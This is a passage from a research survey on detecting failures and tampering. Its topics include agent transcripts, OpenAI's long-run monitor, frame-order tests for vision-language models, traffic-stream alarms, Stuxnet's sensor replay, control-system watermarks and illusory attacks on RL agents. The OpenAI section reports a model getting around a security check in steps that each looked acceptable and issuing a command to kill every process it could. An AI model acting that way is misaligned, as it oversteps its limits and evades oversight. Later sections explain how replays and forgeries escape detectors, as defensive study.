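The search for repeated steps did poorly because few of these agents looped. Agents exactly repeated a tool call or a move between tools in 27% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. More often, the agent gave up early and politely passed the customer to a human. The language model that judged the transcripts was given every step but did no better than chance, partly because some successful runs end with the same hand-off.

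Naagarajan and Streif also replayed each failed run, looking for the first action after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of the 596 failures (11%) contained such an action. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal. The fault was a missing step, so a detector that scores entries one at a time has no entry to flag. The share of failures that contain such an action depends heavily on the agent and the task, and was 87% for a different agent on telecom tasks.

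Even the best detector in the table would be hard to use as an alarm. If it wrongly flags 10% of good runs, only a quarter of its alarms are correct when 5% of all runs fail, and only 6% are correct when 1% fail. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the detector to decide which runs a person should review first.

None of these studies directly compares scoring each step alone with scoring the whole run. A researcher could do so by hiding the earlier conversation from the detector, scoring every step, and then applying the same kind of detector to complete runs. Suitable labels are becoming available. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run and agreed fairly well on its location (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In that paper, a silent failure is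 an unsuccessful run whose last step is labelled correct. Such a run may still contain an earlier mistake, so the most useful runs for this comparison would be failures in which the annotators found no wrong step.

### OpenAI's monitor for long runs

At least one company has moved from checking single actions to checking whole runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that can work on a problem for days. OpenAI paused access to the model after it did things that existing safety tests did not cover. In one case it got around a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable.

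OpenAI then added a monitor that checks the run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, and can pause the session until the user has examined it. It also retrained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. After that it restored limited internal access.

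The evidence for the monitor is thin. OpenAI replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions. It doesn't give the number of cases, the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, though it says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. The model also didn't always attempt the same actions in the replay, which makes a before-and-after comparison less certain. OpenAI says it has observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, but this doesn't rule out circumventions that went unnoticed.

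OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one of them, when the model's commands stopped responding, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, and only a timeout prevented that command from running. A reviewer could have recognised the danger from that one line, so checks on single actions are still useful when a monitor reads the whole run.

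## Swapped video frames and alarms on a video stream

The language model that judged the customer-service runs received every step in order and still did no better than chance. Vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, accept many video frames at once, so they could in principle notice frames in the wrong order. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) tested this in *What's the Catch?* with a benchmark called TimeCatch. They swapped two neighbouring frames in a short sequence and asked the model whether a swap had occurred. In a separate task, they told the model that there was a swap and asked it to locate the swapped frames.

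A swapped sequence contains the same frames as the original, so neither a detector that scores one frame at a time nor a window statistic that ignores order can detect the swap. Two control tasks instead replace one frame with random noise, which is detectable from that frame alone.

### What the models scored

The main test uses sequences of four to eight frames from four sources: simulated collisions in 3D (CLEVRER) and 2D (CRAFT), real driving scenes (DriveLM) and competitive diving (MTL-AQA). Most of the frames are 1 or 1.5 seconds apart. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas removed neighbouring frames that were nearly identical, because nobody could see a swap between them.

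They tested five open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL-8B did best overall. The table gives the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers, where guessing gets 50:

| Source | Swap, Qwen3-VL | Swap, other four | Noise, Qwen3-VL | Noise, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | 51.9 | 49.2–50.5 | 93.3 | 58.1–77.2 |
| CRAFT | 53.3 | 47.6–49.9 | 98.1 | 66.7–80.5 |
| DriveLM | 51.9 | 49.9–53.9 | 99.6 | 60.3–82.0 |
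| MTL-AQA | 57.4 | 45.3–56.2 | 94.1 | 71.6–77.2 |

Longer sequences didn't help, and swap detection stayed near chance on CRAFT sequences of up to 16 frames. Swaps between very different-looking frames were only slightly easier to detect than swaps between similar ones.

People did much better than the models. The 24 paid participants detected swaps with 83.8% accuracy and located them with 86.7% accuracy. On the same sequences, no model scored above 70% for detection or 50% for location on any of the four sources. However, the participants had the advantage of a viewer that let them flip back and forth between frames, which makes a backward jump look like motion.

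### What the noise frames rule out

A frame of random noise among ordinary pictures is an extremely obvious anomaly, yet InternVL3-8B answered only 58.1% of the questions about such frames correctly on CLEVRER. When a model does this poorly on the control, its failure on the harder task of detecting swapped frames is weak evidence of a problem with order, as with the plain autoencoder that missed fog and snow. Only Qwen3-VL passes the control convincingly, so the evidence for a specific weakness with order comes mostly from that one model.

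The prompt included a short description of the scene, such as which objects will collide, and this caused some of the trouble, seemingly by distracting the models. Without the description, InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy at locating the noise frame in the diving sequences rose from 29.6% to 95.6%. Qwen3-VL's accuracy at detecting swaps in diving sequences rose from 57.4% to 74.6%, close to the lowest human result on any source, 75%. Its accuracy rose to 58.9% on CLEVRER but fell by a percentage point on driving scenes.

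Hradil and Sánchez Villegas acknowledge that the control also leaves a difference in difficulty, and they suggest that future tests use plausible frames from elsewhere instead of noise. A model may have to compare such a frame with its neighbours to detect it, but it doesn't need to know their order.

Accuracy on a yes-or-no question can also hide some sensitivity. A model that always answers "no" scores 50%, even if it gives "yes" a higher probability on swapped sequences than on unswapped ones. Computing an AUROC from that probability would reveal the difference.

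Qwen3-VL's score on the location task hints that it has some sensitivity to swaps. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas list 4.3% as the random score on CLEVRER, which appears to count every pair of frames as a possible answer. But the prompt specifies that the swapped frames are consecutive, so guessing among neighbouring pairs would score about 15%. The other four models did no better than this, scoring between 13.1% and 15.4%. Qwen3-VL scored 25.6%, as if it recognised about 12% of the swaps and guessed the rest. Its habit of often choosing position 2 doesn't explain the higher score, because swaps are equally likely at every position, so this habit alone would also score about 15%. A model that recognised 12% of swaps and otherwise guessed would score 53% on the detection task, which is within the margin of error of Qwen3-VL's 51.9%.

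The comparison also doesn't test a very simple rule, so it is unclear how much understanding of the scene the task requires. If an object moves steadily, frames two steps apart differ more than neighbouring frames do. When two neighbouring frames in the middle of a sequence are swapped, the object appears to move two steps forward, one back and two forward, for a total of five steps instead of three. A program could try exchanging each neighbouring pair and report a swap if one exchange makes the total much shorter.

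### Why a model can receive the order and not use it

Hradil and Sánchez Villegas gave the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL a small amount of training in detecting swaps, using 80% of the CLEVRER sequences. Its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.6% to 96.5%. On sources not used in training, it reached 68.1% for diving, 63.6% for CRAFT and 52.7% for driving. Although this was a single training run, it shows that the network receives the order of the frames in a form it can use. Unlike CODiT's network, which was trained on shuffled and reversed clips, the original model had no training that rewarded it for checking the order.

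These models use a mechanism called attention, which lets each part of the input draw on other parts. Attention by itself treats the input as an unordered collection. The models get the order from position numbers attached to the frames, and many also use a rule that each frame may draw only on earlier ones. *Causality Matters* (2025) compared these two sources of order. Reversing the position numbers lowered the probability of the right answer by less than 2%, while reversing the frames and keeping their position numbers lowered it much more.

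Models differ in how much they rely on the order of the frames and on the position numbers. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, also reversed the frames of short videos and left the position numbers as they were. Qwen3-VL tended to follow the frames and describe the reversed event. Molmo2, in which each frame can use information from both earlier and later frames, described the forward event, which it had not been shown. When the position numbers matched the reversed frames, Molmo2 described the reversed event correctly.

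Qwen3-VL uses frame order for some questions. When Rahman shuffled the frames, its accuracy fell by 30 points on questions about the order of events but by only 1 point on questions about speed. Yet its accuracy on the speed questions was 11 points higher with the full video than with one frame. Judging speed takes several frames but not necessarily their order, so a model can benefit from a whole video and still treat it as an unordered window.

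Many older video tests depended even less on frame order. *Lost in Time* found that on the MVBench collection of tests, the video model VideoChat2 gave the same answer to the original and shuffled versions of a video 91% of the time.

These models are also poor fault detectors because they tend to report the usual order of events even when the video shows the opposite. Rahman gave seven models reversed clips, presented as ordinary videos. For six of them, between 59% and 75% of the wrong answers matched the answer for the forward clip, compared with about 37% expected from random errors.

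Larger commercial models also have trouble with timing. In *TimeBlind*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) filmed or collected pairs of videos with nearly identical content but different timing, such as a person shaking a cup and a person holding it still. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers two questions correctly about both videos, and guessing would succeed 6.3% of the time. People got credit for 98.2% of pairs, Gemini 3 Pro for 48.2%, GPT-5 for 46.3% and Qwen3-VL-8B for 19.7%. The two commercial models date from 2025, so their successors may do better. Neither was tested on TimeCatch.

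### From frame scores to an alarm

A traffic camera runs for months, so its operator needs an alarm that works on a continuous stream. Khalili, Bardey and Smyth build one in *STREAM-OOD*, a June 2026 workshop paper, by scoring each frame separately. A pretrained image network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a novelty score measures how poorly that list fits normal traffic. Subtracting the score's mean on normal traffic and dividing by its standard deviation on normal traffic gives the standardised score $Z_t$.

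The method then keeps a running estimate of how long ago the stream last changed regime, for example from normal traffic to snow. At each frame, either the current regime continues or a new one begins, and the probability of a new one is called the hazard. Standard Bayesian change-point detection uses a constant hazard, but STREAM-OOD computes it with a small network from four inputs: $Z_t$, its change since the last frame, its moving average, and the state of a gate. During a long shift, the gate restricts how the system updates its model of normal traffic, so that it doesn't gradually learn to treat snow as normal.

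The data consist of 1,440 hours of video from 30 intersections in New York City, with 679 labelled shifts. The shifts include bad weather, construction, tilted cameras and partly covered lenses, and last from about three minutes to more than 12 hours. The dataset is private, so other researchers can't check the results.

Khalili and colleagues score whole events instead of frames. Time to detect is the delay in frames, and a missed event counts as a delay equal to its full length. The false-alarm rate is the number of alerts that overlap no real event, per hour of normal video. Fragmentation is the average number of separate alerts per event, ideally one.

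| Method | Time to detect, frames | False alarms per hour | Alerts per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Constant hazard of 0.01 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Tuned constant hazard | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Learned hazard | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

CUSUM was slower than the learned hazard and raised more false alarms, so changing its threshold is unlikely to make it match the learned hazard on both. However, the learned hazard was trained on labelled changes, which CUSUM doesn't need. When Khalili and colleagues trained the learned hazard on 20 intersections and tested it on the other ten, it took 3.2 frames to detect a change and raised 1.7 false alarms per hour.

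At 1.6 false alarms per hour, the collection's 739 hours of normal video would still produce about 1,180 of them, compared with 679 real events. Conditions are abnormal 49% of the time in this collection. They are abnormal less often on a typical street, so the ratio of false alarms to real events would be higher there.

The event measures can also give good scores to an alarm that never stops. If the alarm turns on at the start of a recording that contains real events, its delay is zero, it produces one alert per event, and it has no false alarms because its single alert overlaps a real event. Khalili and colleagues use these measures alongside AUROC, which would expose such an alarm, but the share of normal time spent under an alert would be a more direct check.

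### Weak evidence and no evidence

Accumulating scores helps when each frame contains a little evidence. Suppose snow raises the average novelty score by half a standard deviation. The score of a single frame then separates snow from normal weather with an AUROC of only 0.64, but the sum of 30 independent scores reaches 0.97. *Online Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2020) found that accumulating evidence across frames of real footage gave fewer false alarms than deciding on single frames.

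Scores from neighbouring frames are rarely independent, though. If each score has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional frame between them, the sum of 30 scores only reaches 0.70. Summing 30 frames from one second of video may therefore add little to the first frame's score, while summing 30 frames spread over several minutes could add a lot.

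Khalili and colleagues give a lower limit on the average delay when a detector has to keep its false-alarm probability at a small value $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{delay}] \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{D}.$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence between the distributions of single scores after the change and before it. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, an average delay of three frames requires $D$ to be at least 2.3 nats per frame. For normally distributed scores, that is a shift of more than two standard deviations. Most of the shifts in the traffic videos are therefore probably quite obvious in single frames, and the sequence model mainly helps by raising fewer and less fragmented alarms.

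If a fault leaves the distribution of single scores unchanged, $D$ is zero and the limit is infinite. The formula ignores any evidence in the order of the scores, such as their autocorrelation. For example, if the camera's software starts to deliver each pair of frames in reverse order, the frame scores are the same numbers as before and each pair has the same sum, so adding them up for longer doesn't help. STREAM-OOD's network is more likely to detect a frozen camera, because one of its inputs, the change in score since the last frame, would stay at exactly zero. But it would need labelled freezes in its training data to learn that this indicates a fault.

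CUSUM could still help with the reversed pairs if it added up a score that depends on order, such as the answers of a model trained to detect swaps. If such a model is right 63.6% of the time, as on CRAFT, and its errors are independent and equally common on normal and swapped sequences, each new sequence adds 0.15 nats on average once the fault begins. The total would pass a threshold of $\ln 1000$ after about 46 sequences. At the 96.5% accuracy the model reached on CLEVRER, three would be enough. But a single swap affects only one short sequence, so the model has to detect it from that sequence alone.

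## Replayed and forged sensor data

Swapping two frames leaves evidence in their order, but a recording of normal operation contains no such evidence because its readings are genuine and in their original order. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, used such a recording to conceal the attack. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed the attack from the malware's code and information about the plant. The first of Stuxnet's two versions raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges while replaying 21 seconds of earlier sensor readings in a loop. The control-room screens and any software alarms received those readings instead of the current ones.

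Real sensor noise hardly ever repeats exactly, so a program that compared each reading with the one 21 seconds earlier could have detected the loop, unless the readings were rounded so coarsely that repeats were normal. Searching the plant's old logs for an exact match would extend this check to long recordings that never loop. Both checks detect only copying, so they would miss newly generated false readings.

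The second version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the rotors and didn't replay anything, although Langner notes that almost every publication on it says it did. It suspended the normal control program, so a display connected to the controller would have kept showing the speeds from before the attack. This resembles the frozen camera, but a healthy rotor turns at constant speed, so a check for frozen readings would have found nothing unusual.

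### Why the commands still fit the readings

On the simulated lander, a forecasting model could detect some of the delay because old readings didn't match the agent's new actions. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli showed in 2009 that the same comparison often misses a replay. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson, restates the 2009 analysis.

They consider a machine that follows

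$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + v_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the machine's state, $u_k$ the command, $y_k$ the sensor reading, and $w_k$ and $v_k$ are random noise. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of the state. At each step it predicts the next reading from all earlier readings and commands, then corrects its estimate by $K$ times the prediction error. The controller multiplies the corrected estimate by $L$ to get the next command. It chooses $L$ to minimise a cost that combines the squared deviations of the state with the squared size of the commands.

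The detector uses a chi-square test. It squares the prediction errors, divides them by their normal variance, adds the results over a window, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The detector uses the whole history of readings and commands, so it has far more information than a per-datapoint detector.

A replay can still get past it because the controller also receives the recorded readings. It responds to them much as it did on the day of the recording, so it issues nearly the same commands, and the readings fit those commands. Let $d_k$ be the difference between the filter's current prediction of the state and its prediction at the same point in the recording. Then

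$$d_{k+1} = \mathcal{A}\, d_k, \qquad \mathcal{A} = (A+BL)(I-KC).$$

The factor $I-KC$ appears because the same reading corrects both predictions. The factor $A+BL$ carries the remaining difference through the machine's model and the controller. If $\mathcal{A}$ is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication by it shrinks any difference to zero, the prediction errors soon return to their normal distribution, and the alarm rate during the replay falls back to the false-alarm rate. If $\mathcal{A}$ is unstable, the difference grows and the detection rate goes to one. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for controllers with their own memory, and calls the chi-square detector useless in this situation.

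$\mathcal{A}$ describes how the filter and controller behave when the readings stop responding to the controller's commands. With a single state variable and the optimal $K$ and $L$, both factors of $\mathcal{A}$ lie between $-1$ and 1, so $\mathcal{A}$ is always stable and the replay always succeeds eventually. With several variables, the factors are matrices, and their product can be unstable even though the machine runs stably under normal control.

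A scalar example shows how quickly the evidence disappears. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all 1, both kinds of noise have a variance of 1, and the cost is the squared state plus the squared command. The optimal values are then $K = 0.618$ and $L = -0.618$, so $\mathcal{A} = 0.382 \times 0.382 = 0.146$. The variance of the prediction error is 13% above normal at the first step of the replay and 0.3% above normal at the next.

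### A random signal in the commands

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy is to make today's commands differ from those in the recording. The controller adds a small random number $\Delta u_k$, with mean 0 and variance $Q$, to every command. In normal operation this doesn't affect the prediction errors, because the filter knows the full command and allows for it. During a replay, however, the readings contain the machine's response to the random numbers of an earlier day. The difference between the predictions now follows

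$$d_{k+1} = \mathcal{A}\,d_k + B(\Delta u_k - \Delta u'_k),$$

where $\Delta u'_k$ is the old random number, so it never dies out. Researchers call the added signal a physical watermark, after the marks that identify the owner of a film or photograph.

For a machine with one state and one sensor, the average squared prediction error, divided by its normal variance $\mathcal{P}$, rises during a replay from 1 to

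$$1 + \frac{2C^2U}{\mathcal{P}}, \qquad U = \frac{B^2 Q}{1-\mathcal{A}^2}.$$

The factor of 2 arises because the replayed data lack the response to today's signal and contain the response to the old one. The random numbers also make control worse, since they push the machine away from the controller's target. They raise the control cost by $(V + B^2S)\,Q$, where $V$ is the weight on squared commands and $S$, which comes from the controller's design, measures how much a deviation of the state adds to that cost.

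In the example, the cost without the signal is 2.236 per step, and both $\mathcal{P}$ and $V + B^2S$ happen to equal 2.618. An engineer who accepts a 10% higher cost can therefore use a signal with variance 0.085. During a replay, this signal raises the variance of the prediction errors by only 6.7%, so a single squared error would detect the replay with an AUROC of about 0.51.

The chi-square test makes poor use of the signal, because it looks only at the size of the prediction errors. The controller knows which random numbers it sent, so it can also calculate what a missing response should look like and search for that pattern. Liu and colleagues credit this better test to the successor of the 2009 paper, Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2015), in *Physical Authentication of Control Systems*. We can estimate how much it helps in the example by adding up log-likelihood ratios until they reach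 $\ln 1000$, as for the autocorrelated sensor:

| Rise in control cost | Rise in error variance during replay | Steps to alarm, squared errors only | Steps to alarm, using the known signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.67% | about 620,000 | about 4,100 |
| 10% | 6.7% | about 6,500 | about 410 |
| 100% | 67% | about 89 | about 36 |

For weak signals, halving the signal's variance doubles the delay of the better test but quadruples the delay of a test on squared errors. If the controller acts once a second, a 10% rise in cost gets an alarm after about seven minutes with the better test and nearly two hours with squared errors alone. Whether seven minutes is soon enough depends on how quickly the machine can be damaged.

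The 2015 method also lets each random number depend on earlier ones, which gives the engineer more freedom to choose a signal that produces plenty of evidence with little loss of control performance. But a signal that changes slowly is easier to predict, so the method has a setting that limits how strong this dependence can be.

Liu and colleagues survey several other ways to reduce the signal's effect on control. One is to send the signal only periodically. Another leaves the commands alone and has each sensor encode its readings, which the receiver decodes. This doesn't affect control in normal operation, but it can't help if the tampering happens after decoding. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) replaces the random numbers with a delayed copy of the filter's state estimate, and keeps changing the delay. This signal shrinks when the machine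 settles down, so it should disturb control less in quiet periods, but it probably also leaves less evidence for a detector to find.

### Keeping the signal secret

A recording can't respond to new commands, but a forger who understands the machine may be able to calculate the right response. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Rubio-Hernán and colleagues that the original watermark tests miss attackers who know enough about the physical system. Similarly, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues argue in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that passive detectors, which only observe, can fail against someone who knows the machine's model and has access to some of its inputs and outputs.

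Knowing the model isn't enough to forge sensor data freely if the random signal stays secret. In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar study a machine with one input and one output whose sensor can report any values but has no access to the random numbers that the actuator adds. They show that the sensor can't distort its reports significantly without detection. It measures the response to the signal only in combination with random disturbances, so it can't remove the disturbances from its reports and leave the response intact.

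Stuxnet's code ran inside the industrial controller, between the electrical signals and the legitimate control program, so a watermark in the commands would have been hard to keep secret from it. The watermark might still have exposed the attack, because the sensor readings that Stuxnet replayed in a loop didn't change with the commands. This would have required the pressure to respond measurably to small changes in the commands, and the plant to run the test on a separate computer that the malware hadn't altered.

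### Forgeries that match what the agent expects

An attacker who sees every command and knows how the machine responds is the hardest to detect. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) study what an RL agent can detect when such an attacker controls its observations. The agent can compare its history of observations and actions with the known distribution of such histories when nobody interferes. If the forged observations produce exactly the same joint distribution, every possible test has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate, for the same reason that no score of a single reading could reveal the autocorrelated sensor.

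This limit covers even detectors that read the sequence in order, compare it with the actions, or learn from labelled attacks. (Franzmeyer and colleagues write that the false-alarm rate and the miss rate would both be one half. Strictly, the two rates only have to add up to 1, since a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms and misses everything.)

Their simplest example is a one-step task with two possible states, which have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The agent observes the state and chooses an action. If an attacker always shows it the wrong state, its expected reward falls from 1 to 0, but it sees the rarer state two thirds of the time and could notice the change over many runs. Each run contributes 0.23 nats of evidence on average, so an ideal running total would reach $\ln 1000$ after about 30 runs. If the false observations keep the usual proportions of 1/3 and 2/3,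 the expected reward still drops to 1/6, but the agent can't detect the attack over any number of runs, because only the relation between the observation and the true state has changed and the agent never sees the true state.

The attacker needs the agent to be uncertain about what it will observe. If the agent knew exactly where it started and its environment involved no chance, its actions would allow only one series of observations, and any false observation would contradict that series.

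Most forgeries will not match the distribution perfectly. Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the mismatch by the KL divergence between normal and forged histories, and call an attack $\epsilon$-illusory if the divergence is at most $\epsilon$. By a standard inequality, no test with a false-alarm rate of 3% can detect more than about 17% of attacks if the divergence over a whole run is 0.1 nats, or more than about 69% if it is 1 nat. A small mismatch that recurs at every step will therefore become detectable if the run lasts long enough. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) had already defined detectability without assuming any particular test.

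### How the detector did

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this on four simulated machines with PEDM, the forecasting detector of Haider and colleagues. They fed its scores into a CUSUM alarm and set the threshold so that about 3% of normal runs would trigger it. The table gives the share of runs that triggered the alarm, then the agent's average reward. The "unconstrained" attack is an earlier method that isn't designed to avoid detection.

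| Machine | No attack | Unconstrained | $\epsilon$-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%, −189 | 100%, −1,387 | 3.6%, −980 | 3.0%, −1,205 |
| Cartpole | 3.2%, 500 | 100%, 9 | 3.7%, 11 | 3.1%, 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%, 2,595 | 100%, −1,644 | 0%, −241 | 2.9%, 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%, 958 | 95.6%, −762 | 1.6%, −261 | 3.1%, 679 |

The detector caught nearly every unconstrained attack. Against perfect illusory attacks, its alarm rate was within half a percentage point of its rate on normal runs, as the theory requires. These attacks could make larger changes to the observations than the other attacks, yet they reduced the reward by less than a third on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Staying undetectable can therefore limit the damage, although the agent still failed badly on the other three machines.

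The low alarm rates for $\epsilon$-illusory attacks are weaker evidence, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted each attack to the sensitivity of this detector. Another detector might do better. The usual versions of these simulators are random only in their starting positions, so a detector with an exact copy of the simulator could check whether each observation followed from the last one. Any forgery that departed even slightly from the simulator's physics would fail that check.

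The 0% on HalfCheetah suggests that PEDM left some evidence unused. The test used 1,000 runs for each attack, and about 31 alarms would be normal in that many runs, so having none is suspicious. PEDM must have scored the forged runs as more ordinary than real ones. An alarm that also responded to unusually low scores might have caught some of them, just as it could catch correlated noise that shrinks forecast errors.

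Two existing methods for making agents more robust to false observations didn't solve the problem either. At the attack strength in the table, they improved performance under the earlier attacks by only 15% and 8% on average.

### How people did

The study's participants were graduate students who didn't know its purpose. They watched a video of normal operation and then judged whether each of 42 short clips showed the same system. They marked 81% and 83% of the clips from two unconstrained attacks as different, compared with 32% from the $\epsilon$-illusory attack and 34% from normal operation.

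So the students found the illusory clips no more suspicious than the normal ones, but they also wrongly flagged 34% of the normal clips. The sample is also small. Franzmeyer and colleagues report ten participants, but the percentages for each machine are all multiples of 1/54, which fits nine people judging six clips of each kind. Even if every judgment were independent, the difference between 32% and 34% would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the study can't rule out that people have a modest ability to detect these attacks. The Cartpole clips were also only ten frames long.

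### Evidence from another source

The limit applies to tests on the agent's own observations and actions, so a defender can get around it by adding information that the forger doesn't control. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend securing the observation channels, the hardware and the wider system instead of relying on detection software alone. They also assume that the agent can't observe its true reward during the run, so an independent measurement of task performance could reveal an attack that leaves the observations looking normal.

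A second sensor helps only if the attacker can't forge its readings too. At Natanz, Stuxnet's first version had to falsify the readings of several pressure sensors, because if it had falsified only one, the others would have shown that something was wrong. The second version slowed at least 164 centrifuges at a time from 63,000 revolutions per minute almost to a standstill and then sped them up again. Langner thinks that experienced staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard this if they had taken off their protective headsets.
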